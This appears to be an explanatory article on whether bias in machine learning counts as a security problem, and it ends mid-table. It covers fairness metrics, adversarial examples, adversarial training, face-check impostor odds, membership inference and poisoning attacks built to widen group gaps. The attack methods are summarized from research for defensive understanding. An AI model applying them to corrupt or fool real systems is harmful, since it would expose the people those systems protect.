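# Bias, Fairness and Robustness as Security Properties of Machine Learning Systems

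## What do bias, fairness, robustness and security mean for a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use it to screen loan applications, border agencies use it to match travellers' faces to passports, and many people use it to write and answer text. An overall score can hide how such software fails. Fairness researchers study cases where it makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Robustness and security researchers study cases where it breaks down because its inputs no longer resemble its training examples, or because somebody has altered an input to fool it. These fields developed largely separately. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that this is a mistake because fixing one problem often causes or worsens another.

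### Classifiers, loss and the decision boundary

Much of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes a description of a case, x, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a lender, x might hold an applicant's income, debts and years in their current job, and the label is "will repay" or "will default". The function has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Their number ranges from a handful in a simple model to billions in a large neural network.

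Training sets the parameters. The developer collects n past cases with known outcomes, and a loss function ℓ scores each prediction: close to zero when the model gives a high probability to the right label, large when it is confidently wrong. The training loss on the dataset D is the average of these scores:

L(θ; D) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the true label of case i. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, describes the usual procedure, gradient descent. The algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss, makes the change, and repeats until the loss stops falling. The formula does not refer to groups. If nine in ten past applicants come from one group, that group supplies nine-tenths of the terms, and training can reach a low average while the model performs badly on the remaining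 tenth.

If the lender's model uses only income and debt, each applicant can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. The trained classifier divides the sheet into a region where it approves and a region where it refuses, and the line between them is the decision boundary. An applicant deep inside the approval region stays approved if the income figure is slightly off, while an applicant right beside the line may not. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance from an input x to the boundary as the largest ε such that no change to x of size ε or smaller alters the model's answer. The same definition applies to images, which have thousands of dimensions instead of two.

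### Three senses of "bias"

Of these terms, "bias" causes the most confusion because it has several meanings. In fairness research, it means a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people. In statistics, it means the part of a model's error that arises because the model is too simple, or too poorly configured, to capture the pattern in the data. Statisticians contrast it with variance, the error caused by oversensitivity to the particular training examples. In discussions of chatbots, it often means a political slant, such as favouring one party's positions.

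A system can easily be biased in one of these senses and not in another. A program that refuses every loan application has a large statistical bias but no gap in approval rates between groups. A chatbot could favour one political party while serving users of every ethnic group equally well. Papers do not always mark a switch between senses, and Duddu and colleagues use both the fairness sense and the statistical sense within a few pages. Below, "bias" on its own means the difference between groups, and the other two senses are written with an adjective, as in "statistical bias".

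In this literature, fairness is mostly a requirement that some such difference be small. Group fairness applies the requirement to a statistic of the model's decisions, and the choice among the many possible statistics matters a good deal. Individual fairness is a different idea, which requires similar decisions for similar people.

### Three measures on one table

In this example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay a loan; these shares are the groups' base rates. The table also shows whether the applicants the model refused would have repaid, which a real lender never learns.

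| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | 8 |
| Would default, refused | 45 | 72 |
| **Approval rate** | 45% | 24% |
| **True positive rate** (share of repayers approved) | 80% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** (share of defaulters approved) | 10% | 10% |
| **Error rate** | 15% | 12% |

Write Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval), Y for the outcome (1 for repayment) and G for the group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

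Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender fails because the two rates are 45% and 24%. Some people use a ratio instead of a difference, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions a version tied to the "80% rule" of the legal literature. The ratio here is 24/45, or 53%, so the lender would fail that version too.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a better criterion. It compares like with like, repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters:

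Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The case y = 1 requires equal true positive rates, and the case y = 0 requires equal false positive rates. The lender meets both conditions exactly, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. A weaker version, called equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

Accuracy parity requires equal overall error rates:

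Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = B)

The model makes 15 mistakes about group A and 12 about group B, so it narrowly fails to be equally accurate for both. In practice, developers allow a tolerance. Tran and colleagues require each group's error rate to be within some α of the overall rate, which is 13.5% here, so the lender passes if α is two percentage points and fails if it is one. Names for the three measures also vary. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls them statistical parity, equality of odds and equality of accuracy.

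If the lender enforces demographic parity by raising group B's approvals to 45, at least 17 of the 21 extra loans go to people who will default, because only four of the refused applicants are creditworthy. If all four are approved, group B's true positive rate rises to 100%, its false positive rate to 31% and its error rate to 25%. The decisions no longer satisfy equalized odds, and the gap in error rates between the groups grows from three percentage points to ten.

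When a model has the same true and false positive rates in both groups but base rates differ, its approval rates can match across the groups only if it approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Its error rates can match only if it refuses repayers at the same rate as it approves defaulters. A model that meets both conditions approves half of the repayers and half of the defaulters, so it is no more useful than a coin toss.

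Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. It rules out even a perfect predictor whenever outcomes differ between groups. It also permits a lender to pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on the second group. Both objections seem right, but they treat the recorded outcomes as a fair standard. If past discrimination helped to produce a group's defaults, a measure that conditions on default will reflect that discrimination, which may be a reason to prefer demographic parity.

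### Data, training, outputs

A developer can intervene at any of three places to narrow a gap. Deleting the column that records group membership does not work. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and point out that other features usually predict group membership.

Interventions on the data come before training and leave the training procedure unchanged. The developer might collect more cases from a poorly represented group or, as in Cresswell's example, balance the groups.

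Interventions on training change the quantity that the algorithm minimizes. Tran and colleagues write the standard penalty form like this, with D_g for the training cases from group g:

minimize over θ: L(θ; D) + λ · Σ |L(θ; D_g) − L(θ; D)|

The sum runs over the groups, and λ sets how heavily gaps are penalized. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and one candidate model has losses of 0.50 and 0.30 on them, averaging 0.40, while another has losses of 0.45 and 0.41, averaging 0.43. With λ at zero, training selects the first model because its average loss is lower. The gaps to the average sum to 0.20 for the first model and 0.04 for the second, so with any λ above about 0.19, training selects the second model, and the developer accepts a slightly worse average for a much smaller gap. The penalty applies to loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate, so equal losses do not guarantee equal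 error rates. Related methods drop the penalty and minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss.

Interventions on outputs change how the lender uses the trained model's answers without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for equalized odds. If the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", the correction consists of four approval probabilities, one for each combination of the model's answer and the applicant's group. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the four that reduce accuracy the least while making true and false positive rates equal across groups. The method takes little compute and needs no retraining. However, it needs each applicant's group when the lender makes a decision, whereas the penalty method uses that information only during training. It may also decide some applications at random.

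### Robustness to changed data and to attack

A robust model keeps working when conditions change. Conditions can change without anyone intending it, as in a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. A lender faces one if it trains a model on applications from years of low unemployment and keeps using it through a recession. The mix of applicants may change, or income may predict repayment less well than before. Developers commonly estimate accuracy by testing on a held-back part of their dataset, but this test can't reveal either problem because the held-back cases come from the same time and place as the training data.

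An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The basic recipe turns training around. Training holds the data fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss; an attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does so in one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

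The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the loss, and the attacker shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted range of change.

An attacker can do this without seeing inside the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, reports that recent methods can fool a classifier using only its answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring without computing any gradients.

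Tran and colleagues measure the danger with the robust error, the probability that some change of size ε or less leaves the model with a wrong answer. Robust error is the sum of natural error, which covers inputs the model already gets wrong, and boundary error, which covers inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. If a model misreads 50 of 1,000 images, and an attacker could cause it to misread another 300 with changes of this size, its natural error is 5%, its boundary error is 30% and its robust error is 35%.

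The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E { max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over cases (x, y). The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging δ for each input, and the developer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters under which even that δ does little harm. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD on each batch of training images, updates the parameters on the altered images, and repeats with fresh attacks on the updated model. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10,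 a set of small colour photographs. Generating the attacks takes a great deal of computation, and Vassilev and colleagues note that accuracy on unaltered inputs usually drops.

### Security goals and the threat model

Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines information security by three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that people can reach and use it promptly and reliably.

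Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to the lender. An attacker who extracts past applicants' records from the model breaches confidentiality (machine learning researchers tend to say "privacy"). One who floods it with inputs chosen to take as long as possible to process attacks availability. Integrity has to be read more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues say an attacker violates a model's integrity by forcing it to perform against its intended purpose, and an adversarial example does that without changing any stored file. Poisoning, the corruption of training data to change how the trained model behaves, fits the statutory wording more closely. It is disputed whether a gap between groups that no attacker produced can also count as a security failure.

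A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues grade knowledge from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries. The capabilities they list include control over the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, its source code and its inputs when it is in use. One threat model for the lender is an applicant who wants a loan, sees only approvals and refusals, and can overstate income by up to 5%. Another is a data broker who wants a rival's customers refused, knows the training method, and can insert false records. A defence against the applicant may not stop the broker, so calling a model secure means little unless the attacker is specified. The set S in adversarial training is part of a threat model. If S allows only faint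 changes to each pixel, a model that resists all of them may still misread a road sign with black and white stickers on it.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

"The model is 95% accurate" is an average-case claim, because it describes how often the model is right on cases drawn from some population. The three group fairness measures are also average-case claims, with the average taken within each group. Robustness to attack is a worst-case claim, because it covers every change in S, including the one an attacker would pick. Robust error combines the two by taking the error under the worst change in S for each person and then averaging over people.

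The distinction matters because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a model fails on one input in a thousand, ordinary users will see a failure about once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who finds such an input and keeps submitting it can cause a failure nearly every time.

It also changes what a test can establish. If a model errs on 100 of 1,000 randomly drawn cases, its true error rate in that population is probably within two percentage points of 10%. A failed attack doesn't give similar assurance, because a better one may succeed. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out rare, more damaging changes that PGD had missed, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a later study that broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. Mathematical certificates can rule out successful attacks for some models and some sets S, but they usually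 reduce accuracy or require more computation. Without a certificate, robust accuracy measured by attack may be too high but, sampling error aside, not too low, whereas a measured gap between groups may be wrong in either direction.

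## When is bias a security problem?

People who call bias a security problem may mean any of three things. The first is that attackers can exploit the mistakes a system makes more often about one group. The second is that attackers can damage fairness by tampering with a system so that it stops serving groups equally well. The third is that security controls protect some groups less well than others, as when a face-scanning login keeps strangers out of some customers' accounts less reliably.

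These claims need different evidence. Showing that attackers can use a bias requires describing an attacker who gains from it. Showing that they can damage fairness requires an attack that widens a gap between groups, most obviously by poisoning the training data. Unequal protection can be shown without an attack, by measuring the control's error rates for each group.

The lender that raised group B's approvals to reach demographic parity created a bias that a fraudster could exploit. It approved 31% of the group B applicants who would default, against 10% in group A. A fraudster who never intends to repay therefore roughly triples the chance of getting a loan if they can fill in the form to look like a member of group B. If the lender had instead refused half of group B's creditworthy applicants and only a fifth of group A's, the gap would be unfair. It would harm the refused applicants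 and lose the lender good customers, but it would be hard to exploit because nobody would get a loan more easily by pretending to belong to group B.

The same bias can be a security problem in one use of a model and not in another. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces an entry from AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, about a public language model that rates whether a text is positive or negative. The model gives skewed ratings to a neutral sentence stating the country where a film was shot. A Twitter user demonstrated this in March 2022, and the model's documentation now lists it as a known bias. AVID files the entry under ethics, with group fairness as a subcategory. If a film site used the model to rank films by the sentiment of their reviews, a rival could lower a film's rank by posting reviews that mention a low-rated country, even if those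 reviews contained no criticism. If a scholar used the model to study film reviews, the bias would distort the results without any attacker.

### The German case for treating bias as security

On 24 July 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a white paper that treats bias in AI as a risk to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Jonas Ditz and Elmar Lichtmeß wrote it for developers, providers and operators of AI systems in every sector. It covers 11 types of bias and 13 techniques for reducing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published white paper on bias in Artificial*.

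The German data protection site datenschutz notizen summarizes the argument. Ditz and Lichtmeß describe biases as attack vectors in general and, on confidentiality, describe attackers who use an existing bias to extract sensitive data from a model. Their example for biometric access control is a system that fails to recognize people of a certain ethnicity and so wrongly refuses or grants them access. CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems* gives a similar example from the white paper, in which skewed training data causes a face recognition system to misidentify members of some ethnic groups. Such errors can let in an unauthorized person, which is a familiar kind of security breach, or shut out someone entitled to enter, which is a loss of availability.

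The examples support more than one of the claims. Extracting data through a bias requires an attacker, but an employee can be locked out without one, so the lockout belongs under unequal service from a security control. The white paper is persuasive about both problems, though they call for different responses. An operator might limit queries to counter data extraction, but that would not help a locked-out employee.

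The list of 11 types also uses the word "bias" for more than differences between groups of people. *Bias und Halluzinationen von KI-Systemen* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains that the BSI sorts its types by the stage at which they arise, from data collection through training and evaluation to use and monitoring. One type is historical bias, in which data reflect outdated views or conditions. The white paper's example is a recruitment system trained on records from a time when employers hired far more men. An outsider has little to gain from exploiting that gap. Another type is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It plainly matters for security, since an analyst who trusts a malware detector will not recheck a file it has passed. But it is a habit of human judgement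 and need not involve any difference between groups. Some of the white paper's support for the link between bias and security therefore relies on a broader sense of "bias" than the one fairness researchers use.

The BSI also has a practical reason to deal with fairness. Its *Artificial Intelligence* web page lists three areas where AI and IT security meet: attacks on AI systems, AI as an aid to defenders, and AI in the hands of attackers. All three involve an adversary. Yet the agency's Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2019, covers fairness and non-discrimination along with robustness, integrity and security. The centre coordinates the test criteria and tools that auditors need before anyone can certify an AI system. An auditor who is already measuring a system's errors can break them down by group with little extra work, whatever definition of security they use.

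The white paper recommends that organizations make named people responsible for bias, look for it throughout a system's life, and prefer changing the data and training over correcting the outputs. These recommendations would look familiar to a security team. However, datenschutz notizen notes that they do not generally bind companies.

### Why AI vulnerabilities can resemble bias

Security specialists made an earlier argument for bringing the fields together. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on vulnerabilities in AI systems, with participants from industry, academia, law and government. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that several participants thought AI vulnerabilities might be closer to algorithmic bias than to traditional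 software flaws in some important respects.

A traditional flaw usually has an address. A programmer forgot to check the length of an input, say, and another programmer finds the line, corrects it and sends out a patch. Musser and colleagues describe several ways in which AI vulnerabilities depart from this pattern:

- They generally arise from an interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers often can't predict them before training is complete.
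- A fix may require retraining the model at considerable expense. It may make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and sometimes no fix is feasible.
- A vulnerability may disappear or change when the developer updates the model with new data, and it may exist in one locally adjusted copy and not in another.
- People disagree about what counts. Sunglasses make a face harder to recognize, but wearing them is hardly an attack.

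Nearly all of this applies to a gap between groups. The gap comes from data and training together, and no single line of code contains it. Closing it can reduce accuracy, as in the penalty example, where the model with the smaller gap had the higher average loss. The gap may also change when the data change. And people disagree about which gap counts. The lender's decisions, for example, met equalized odds but failed demographic parity.

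The resemblance gives security researchers a good reason to learn from fairness researchers, as Musser and colleagues recommend, because fairness researchers have long studied how poor data and design choices lead to harmful failures. But the resemblance doesn't make bias a type of vulnerability, since two problems can have the same causes and remedies while violating different requirements. Musser and colleagues list bias and discrimination as "other negative properties" alongside vulnerabilities. Workshop participants also thought that existing security systems for cataloguing flaws, scoring their severity and disclosing them to vendors were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities.

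The definition of a vulnerability that Musser and colleagues adopt is more useful than the analogy for deciding when bias is a security problem. It comes from a guide by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, and defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". According to the guide, the causes include design decisions and changes in the environment, so a vulnerability need not be deliberate. A gap caused by unbalanced training data can qualify as easily as one planted by an attacker.

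Whether a bias is a vulnerability then depends on the policy. Suppose a bank's policy is that a stranger should get past its face check in no more than one attempt in 10,000. A much higher rate for a small group of customers may not violate the policy if it concerns the average over all customers, but is a vulnerability by definition if the policy applies to every group. The bank may never have written down which it meant, leaving that part of the policy implicit. A customer who reads that the face check stops all but one stranger in 10,000 will reasonably assume that this applies to their own account.

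### Does security need an adversary?

The main objection to treating bias as a security problem is that security concerns what an adversary can do. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of an integrity violation, for instance, requires an attacker. On this view, a hiring model that undervalues women is discriminatory and inaccurate, but calling it insecure only makes the word less precise. If every harmful error were a security failure, security would include all of quality control, and a threat model would no longer help anyone decide what to defend against.

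The objection also has an institutional version, which is that security teams know how to find weaknesses and stop intruders but have no special competence to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds. That choice depends on what a society owes to people harmed by past discrimination. Musser and colleagues already warn organizations against handing AI vulnerabilities to existing security teams without more training and resources, and fairness would take those teams further from what they know. Bias also has its own regulators. The same report mentions guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on AI that might break civil rights, anti-discrimination or consumer protection law, which a discriminatory lending model can do without being insecure.

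These are good reasons not to call every bias a security problem, but they do not show that no bias is one. A security problem requires only a possible adversary, just as a lock that any key can open is defective even if no burglar has tried it. The objection applies to the gap in the hiring model, because it is hard to say who would exploit that gap and how. It does not apply to the bank's face check, because a thief would plainly want to get into customers' accounts.

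Fairness can be worth defending from attackers even when an existing bias is of no use to them. Suppose a data broker corrupts a lender's model so that it refuses more applicants from one district. The broker is an adversary, and the resulting gap is its goal. American anti-hacking law might cover this. Musser and colleagues point out that one section of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorized damage to a protected computer, and that the Act defines damage broadly enough to include any loss of integrity or availability in data or software. They also say it is unclear whether the Act covers some attacks on AI, since many of its provisions depend on unauthorized access, which an attacker may not need.

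### Britain takes bias out of an institute's remit

The British government separated bias from security in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute had previously addressed the danger that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce social biases, and had invited grant applications on such topics.

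Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, criticized the change. He said that AI harms related to bias and discrimination were well established, that the government no longer seemed to consider them a priority, and that it was unclear who would now deal with them. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, had said at the time of the announcement that the institute had focused on security from the start. That focus is compatible with its earlier work on bias and doesn't explain why the work should stop. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias instead, but it had not answered by the time the article appeared.

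Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, answered on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said this matched what the public expected of such a body. The wider department would continue to deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination.

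The government did not claim that bias was unimportant, but it only partly answered Birtwistle's question about responsibility. Supporting new remedies is different from testing models for bias, and Kyle named no body that would do the testing.

Kyle's letter supports the adversary objection less than it first appears to. It also says that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people who misuse them. An institute that studies models which cause harm without a malicious user does not require a human attacker for a problem to count as a security problem. Its remit reflects a judgement about which dangers are gravest for the country, and one can accept that judgement and still think that some biases are security weaknesses. For example, the remit includes fraud, and a face check would be relevant to fraud if fraudsters passed it more easily when impersonating members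 of one group.

This also makes the contrast with Germany less sharp. The BSI helps to develop criteria for judging whether a product is fit to use, and a product's errors about particular groups are relevant to that judgment. The British institute studies threats to national security and has to choose among them. They could keep these separate remits without contradicting each other about how a face recognition system behaves at a door.

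### An impostor at a face check

A face recognition system that verifies identity compares a new picture with the stored picture of the person someone claims to be. It calculates a similarity score and accepts the claim if the score exceeds a threshold. The system can wrongly accept an impostor, which is called a false match, or wrongly reject the right person, which is called a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

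These errors can differ between groups. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that face recognition datasets which over-represent light-skinned people lead to higher error rates for others. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini became interested in the subject because face software did not recognize Black people's faces at all, according to datenschutz notizen. Such a failure excludes legitimate users, but we can't infer from it how easily the system would accept an impostor, so a security assessment has to measure the false match rate separately.

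Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for most people and 1 in 1,000 for one group, where each rate applies to comparisons between two members of the same group. (The numbers are for illustration.) If p is the false match rate and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 attempts, an attacker's chance of success is about 1% against most people and 9.5% against the group with the higher rate. For an even chance of success, the attacker would need about 6,900 attempts against most people and about 690 against the group.

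| Independent attempts | False match rate 1 in 10,000 | False match rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If one impostor presents the same face to the same account 100 times, the system will give similar scores each time, so the later attempts add little to the chance of success. The formula fits better if 100 different people try, or if one person tries 100 different accounts. In the extreme case where every repeat has the same result as the first attempt, the chances stay at 0.01% and 0.1%. The difference between the groups is still tenfold, but the absolute risk is much smaller than with independent attempts.

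A bank can limit the number of attempts on each account. With a limit of five, an impostor's chance of success is at most about 0.05% against a majority customer and 0.5% against a member of the group. The limit lowers the risk for everyone but doesn't change the ratio between the two risks. It also doesn't stop a criminal from trying 100 accounts once each. If all 100 belong to members of the group, the chance of getting into at least one is the same 9.5%.

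Who suffers depends on what the face check protects. If it protects individual bank accounts, members of the group bear the extra risk, because the same product gives them a tenth of the protection against impostors that everyone else gets. If it protects a shared building, the weakness endangers everyone inside.

In a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 employees, 50 belong to the group with the higher rate. The door requires a badge and a matching face. A gang has copied 50 badges and sends an impostor from the badge owner's group with each one. If the gang copied badges at random, its chance of getting somebody in is about 0.7%. If it copied the badges of the 50 employees in the higher-rate group, the chance is 4.9%. Knowing about the bias makes the attack almost seven times as likely to succeed, and once an impostor is inside, the lower rate for the other employees no longer protects the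 laboratory.

The average false match rate across the 1,000 employees is about 1 in 6,900. A buyer who asked the supplier only for an average better than 1 in 5,000 would accept this system. An average is the right summary if impostors pick their targets at random, but attackers have good reason not to. For security, the rate for the worst-protected group is more informative, provided the test has enough comparisons from that group to estimate it. A small test could easily miss a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

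### Repairing the gap, and getting around the matcher

The laboratory could raise the threshold until the group's false match rate falls to 1 in 10,000. This would remove the weakness the gang exploited, but the system would also refuse more legitimate employees. Raising the threshold for everyone would give the majority stricter protection than the laboratory wanted, along with more refusals. The laboratory could instead raise it only for the group, but the extra refusals would then fall on people the system already served badly. The system would also need a record of each employee's group, a difficulty that Hardt and colleagues' correction of outputs shares.

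Equalizing false matches can therefore widen the gap in false non-matches. Both errors affect fairness and security. An employee whom the door refuses every morning has lost reliable access. A guard who keeps seeing the system reject the same colleagues may also start waving them through, and an impostor can then target the guard. Retraining the model on more pictures from the group is the better fix if it works, because better separation between different faces can reduce both errors at once.

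Even if the false match rate is low for every group, an attacker can still impersonate a target by holding up a photograph of them, playing a video or wearing a mask. These attacks do not require the attacker's own face to resemble the target's, as a false match does. A good matcher should accept a good photograph of the right person, so the defence depends on spoof detection, a separate check that tries to tell a live face from a copy. This check can wrongly pass a copy or refuse a live person, and the rate of either error can vary between groups.

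Suppose a spoof detector passes 2% of photographs of majority customers and 6% of photographs of customers in another group, and the matcher accepts all the photographs that pass. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts then has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once against the majority and a 46% chance against the other group. Customers in that group would remain more exposed even if the matcher's false match rates were equal across groups. A detector that rejects live people from one group more often also shuts them out more often, even if the matcher recognizes them without difficulty. An operator needs all of these rates by group, because an overall accuracy figure for either component can hide the one an attacker would exploit.

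### When a fairness intervention exposes its beneficiaries

Face checks mainly concern integrity and availability. The link with confidentiality is less direct, and an intervention meant to help a group can make its members' confidentiality easier to attack.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the developer used it to train the model. The answer can reveal sensitive information, such as the person's diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a particular illness. *AI Security Map* (2025) links this attack to leaks of personal information and lists differential privacy and federated learning among the defences. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model, usually by adding random noise. Federated learning trains a model across several devices or organizations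 without collecting their raw data in one place.

In a simple attack, the attacker calculates the model's loss on the person's record and guesses "member" if it is below some cut-off, because a model often fits the records it trained on better than new ones. The attack works well if the model has memorized its training records, which makes their losses much lower than those of new records, but the guess is little better than chance if the losses are similar.

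The risk of memorization is especially high for a small group when a fairness intervention pushes the model to perform well on the group's few training records. The penalty on differences in training loss, for instance, shrinks as the model lowers group B's training loss, whether the model has learned a pattern that holds for other members of group B or has memorized 40 individual records.

The invented figures below show the second outcome. Each percentage is the share of records whose loss is below the attacker's cut-off, and the last column shows how often the attack is right when half the records come from the training data.

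| | Training records below cut-off | New records below cut-off | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 82% | 78% | 52% |
| Group B, before the intervention | 30% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Group B, after the intervention | 80% | 30% | 75% |

The intervention seems to have succeeded on the training data, because low losses are now almost as common in group B as in group A. On new records, however, only 30% of group B has low losses, compared with 78% of group A. The model's predictions for group B have improved little, while an attacker can now identify the training records in that group three times out of four. Measuring the gap between the groups on held-back data would show that the intervention failed, and comparing each group's training loss with its loss on new data would reveal the leak.

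Fairness does not always carry this risk. If the developer collects more cases from group B, the model may learn a pattern that works equally well on new members of the group, so training records no longer stand out. A penalty can also narrow the gap by raising group A's loss, which lowers accuracy but gives an attacker no additional help against group B. The risk is greatest when the group is small, the model is flexible enough to memorize, and the developer enforces equality only on the training data.

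Differential privacy would make the attack harder, but it can bring back the original inequality because the same amount of noise obscures a pattern based on 40 records more than one based on thousands. Protecting group B's records from inference may therefore reduce the accuracy that the fairness intervention was supposed to give them. An average attack accuracy hides this trade-off, just as the laboratory's average false match rate hid its weak point. If group B supplies one record in 20, an attack that is right 75% of the time on its members and 52% of the time on everyone else is right about 53% of the time overall.

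## Can an attacker make a model unfair by corrupting its training data?

A data broker who wants a lender to refuse more applicants from one district has to act before the lender trains its model. The broker supplies some of the training records but doesn't alter the model or any later application. If the attack works, the lender itself trains an unfair model on data it believes is sound.

The damage the broker can do depends on its power over the records. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies two fairly weak attackers. One can only choose which genuine records enter the dataset. The other can also flip labels, for example by recording people who repaid as defaulters. Chang and colleagues consider these attackers more realistic than one who invents whole loan applications, since anyone who helps to collect or label the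 data could do either. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) adds an attacker who can alter the other entries in a record. All of these attackers know the clean training data, the type of model and the fairness constraint.

Attackers also have different aims. Some may want a wide gap with unchanged accuracy, so that nobody looks for a problem, while others may want the model to make more mistakes overall and widen the gap in the process.

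### An optimization inside an optimization

Write D for the clean data, P for the attacker's records and θ* for the parameters that training produces. The attacker's problem is then

maximize over P: Gap(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimizes L(θ; D ∪ P)

The developer solves the inner problem by training the model. To solve the outer one, the attacker chooses some records, works out which model the developer will get from them, measures that model's gap on separate clean data, and changes the records to widen the gap. Retraining a model to test every candidate record would take far too long, and much of the research is therefore about shortcuts.

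In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) replace the gap in approval rates with a measure that changes smoothly, because an approval rate jumps whenever one decision flips. They relabel a validation set, marking everyone in the disadvantaged group "approve" and everyone in the advantaged group "refuse", whatever their real outcomes. The model's loss on these labels is highest when it refuses the disadvantaged group and approves the other, so the attacker maximizes that loss. The algorithm starts from a genuine record with its label flipped. It calculates how a small change to the record's features would shift the trained parameters, changes the features in the direction that most increases the loss, and repeats until the loss stops rising. Every feature stays within the range of the real data.

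Solans and colleagues tried this on 2,000 synthetic records and on COMPAS, a set of about 6,000 criminal records from Broward County, Florida, that researchers use to predict rearrest within two years. On both datasets, the attack widened the gaps in favourable decisions and in error rates, and affected accuracy less. It also worked when the attacker had no access to the model or its training data and tuned the false records on a substitute. The effects of this version became erratic once the false records passed about 20%, and it sometimes cut accuracy enough for a developer to notice. An ordinary poisoning attack, designed only to lower accuracy, affected fairness much less, so the wider gaps are not just a side effect of lower accuracy.

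Van and colleagues added 211 poisoned records to 2,111 clean ones from COMPAS, a 10% increase, and let the attacker set the relative weight of accuracy and fairness. The table shows attacks aimed only at fairness. Each cell gives the gap on test data in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over five runs.

| Limit on the gap in training | No attack | Attacker selects genuine records | Attacker can also flip one feature per record |
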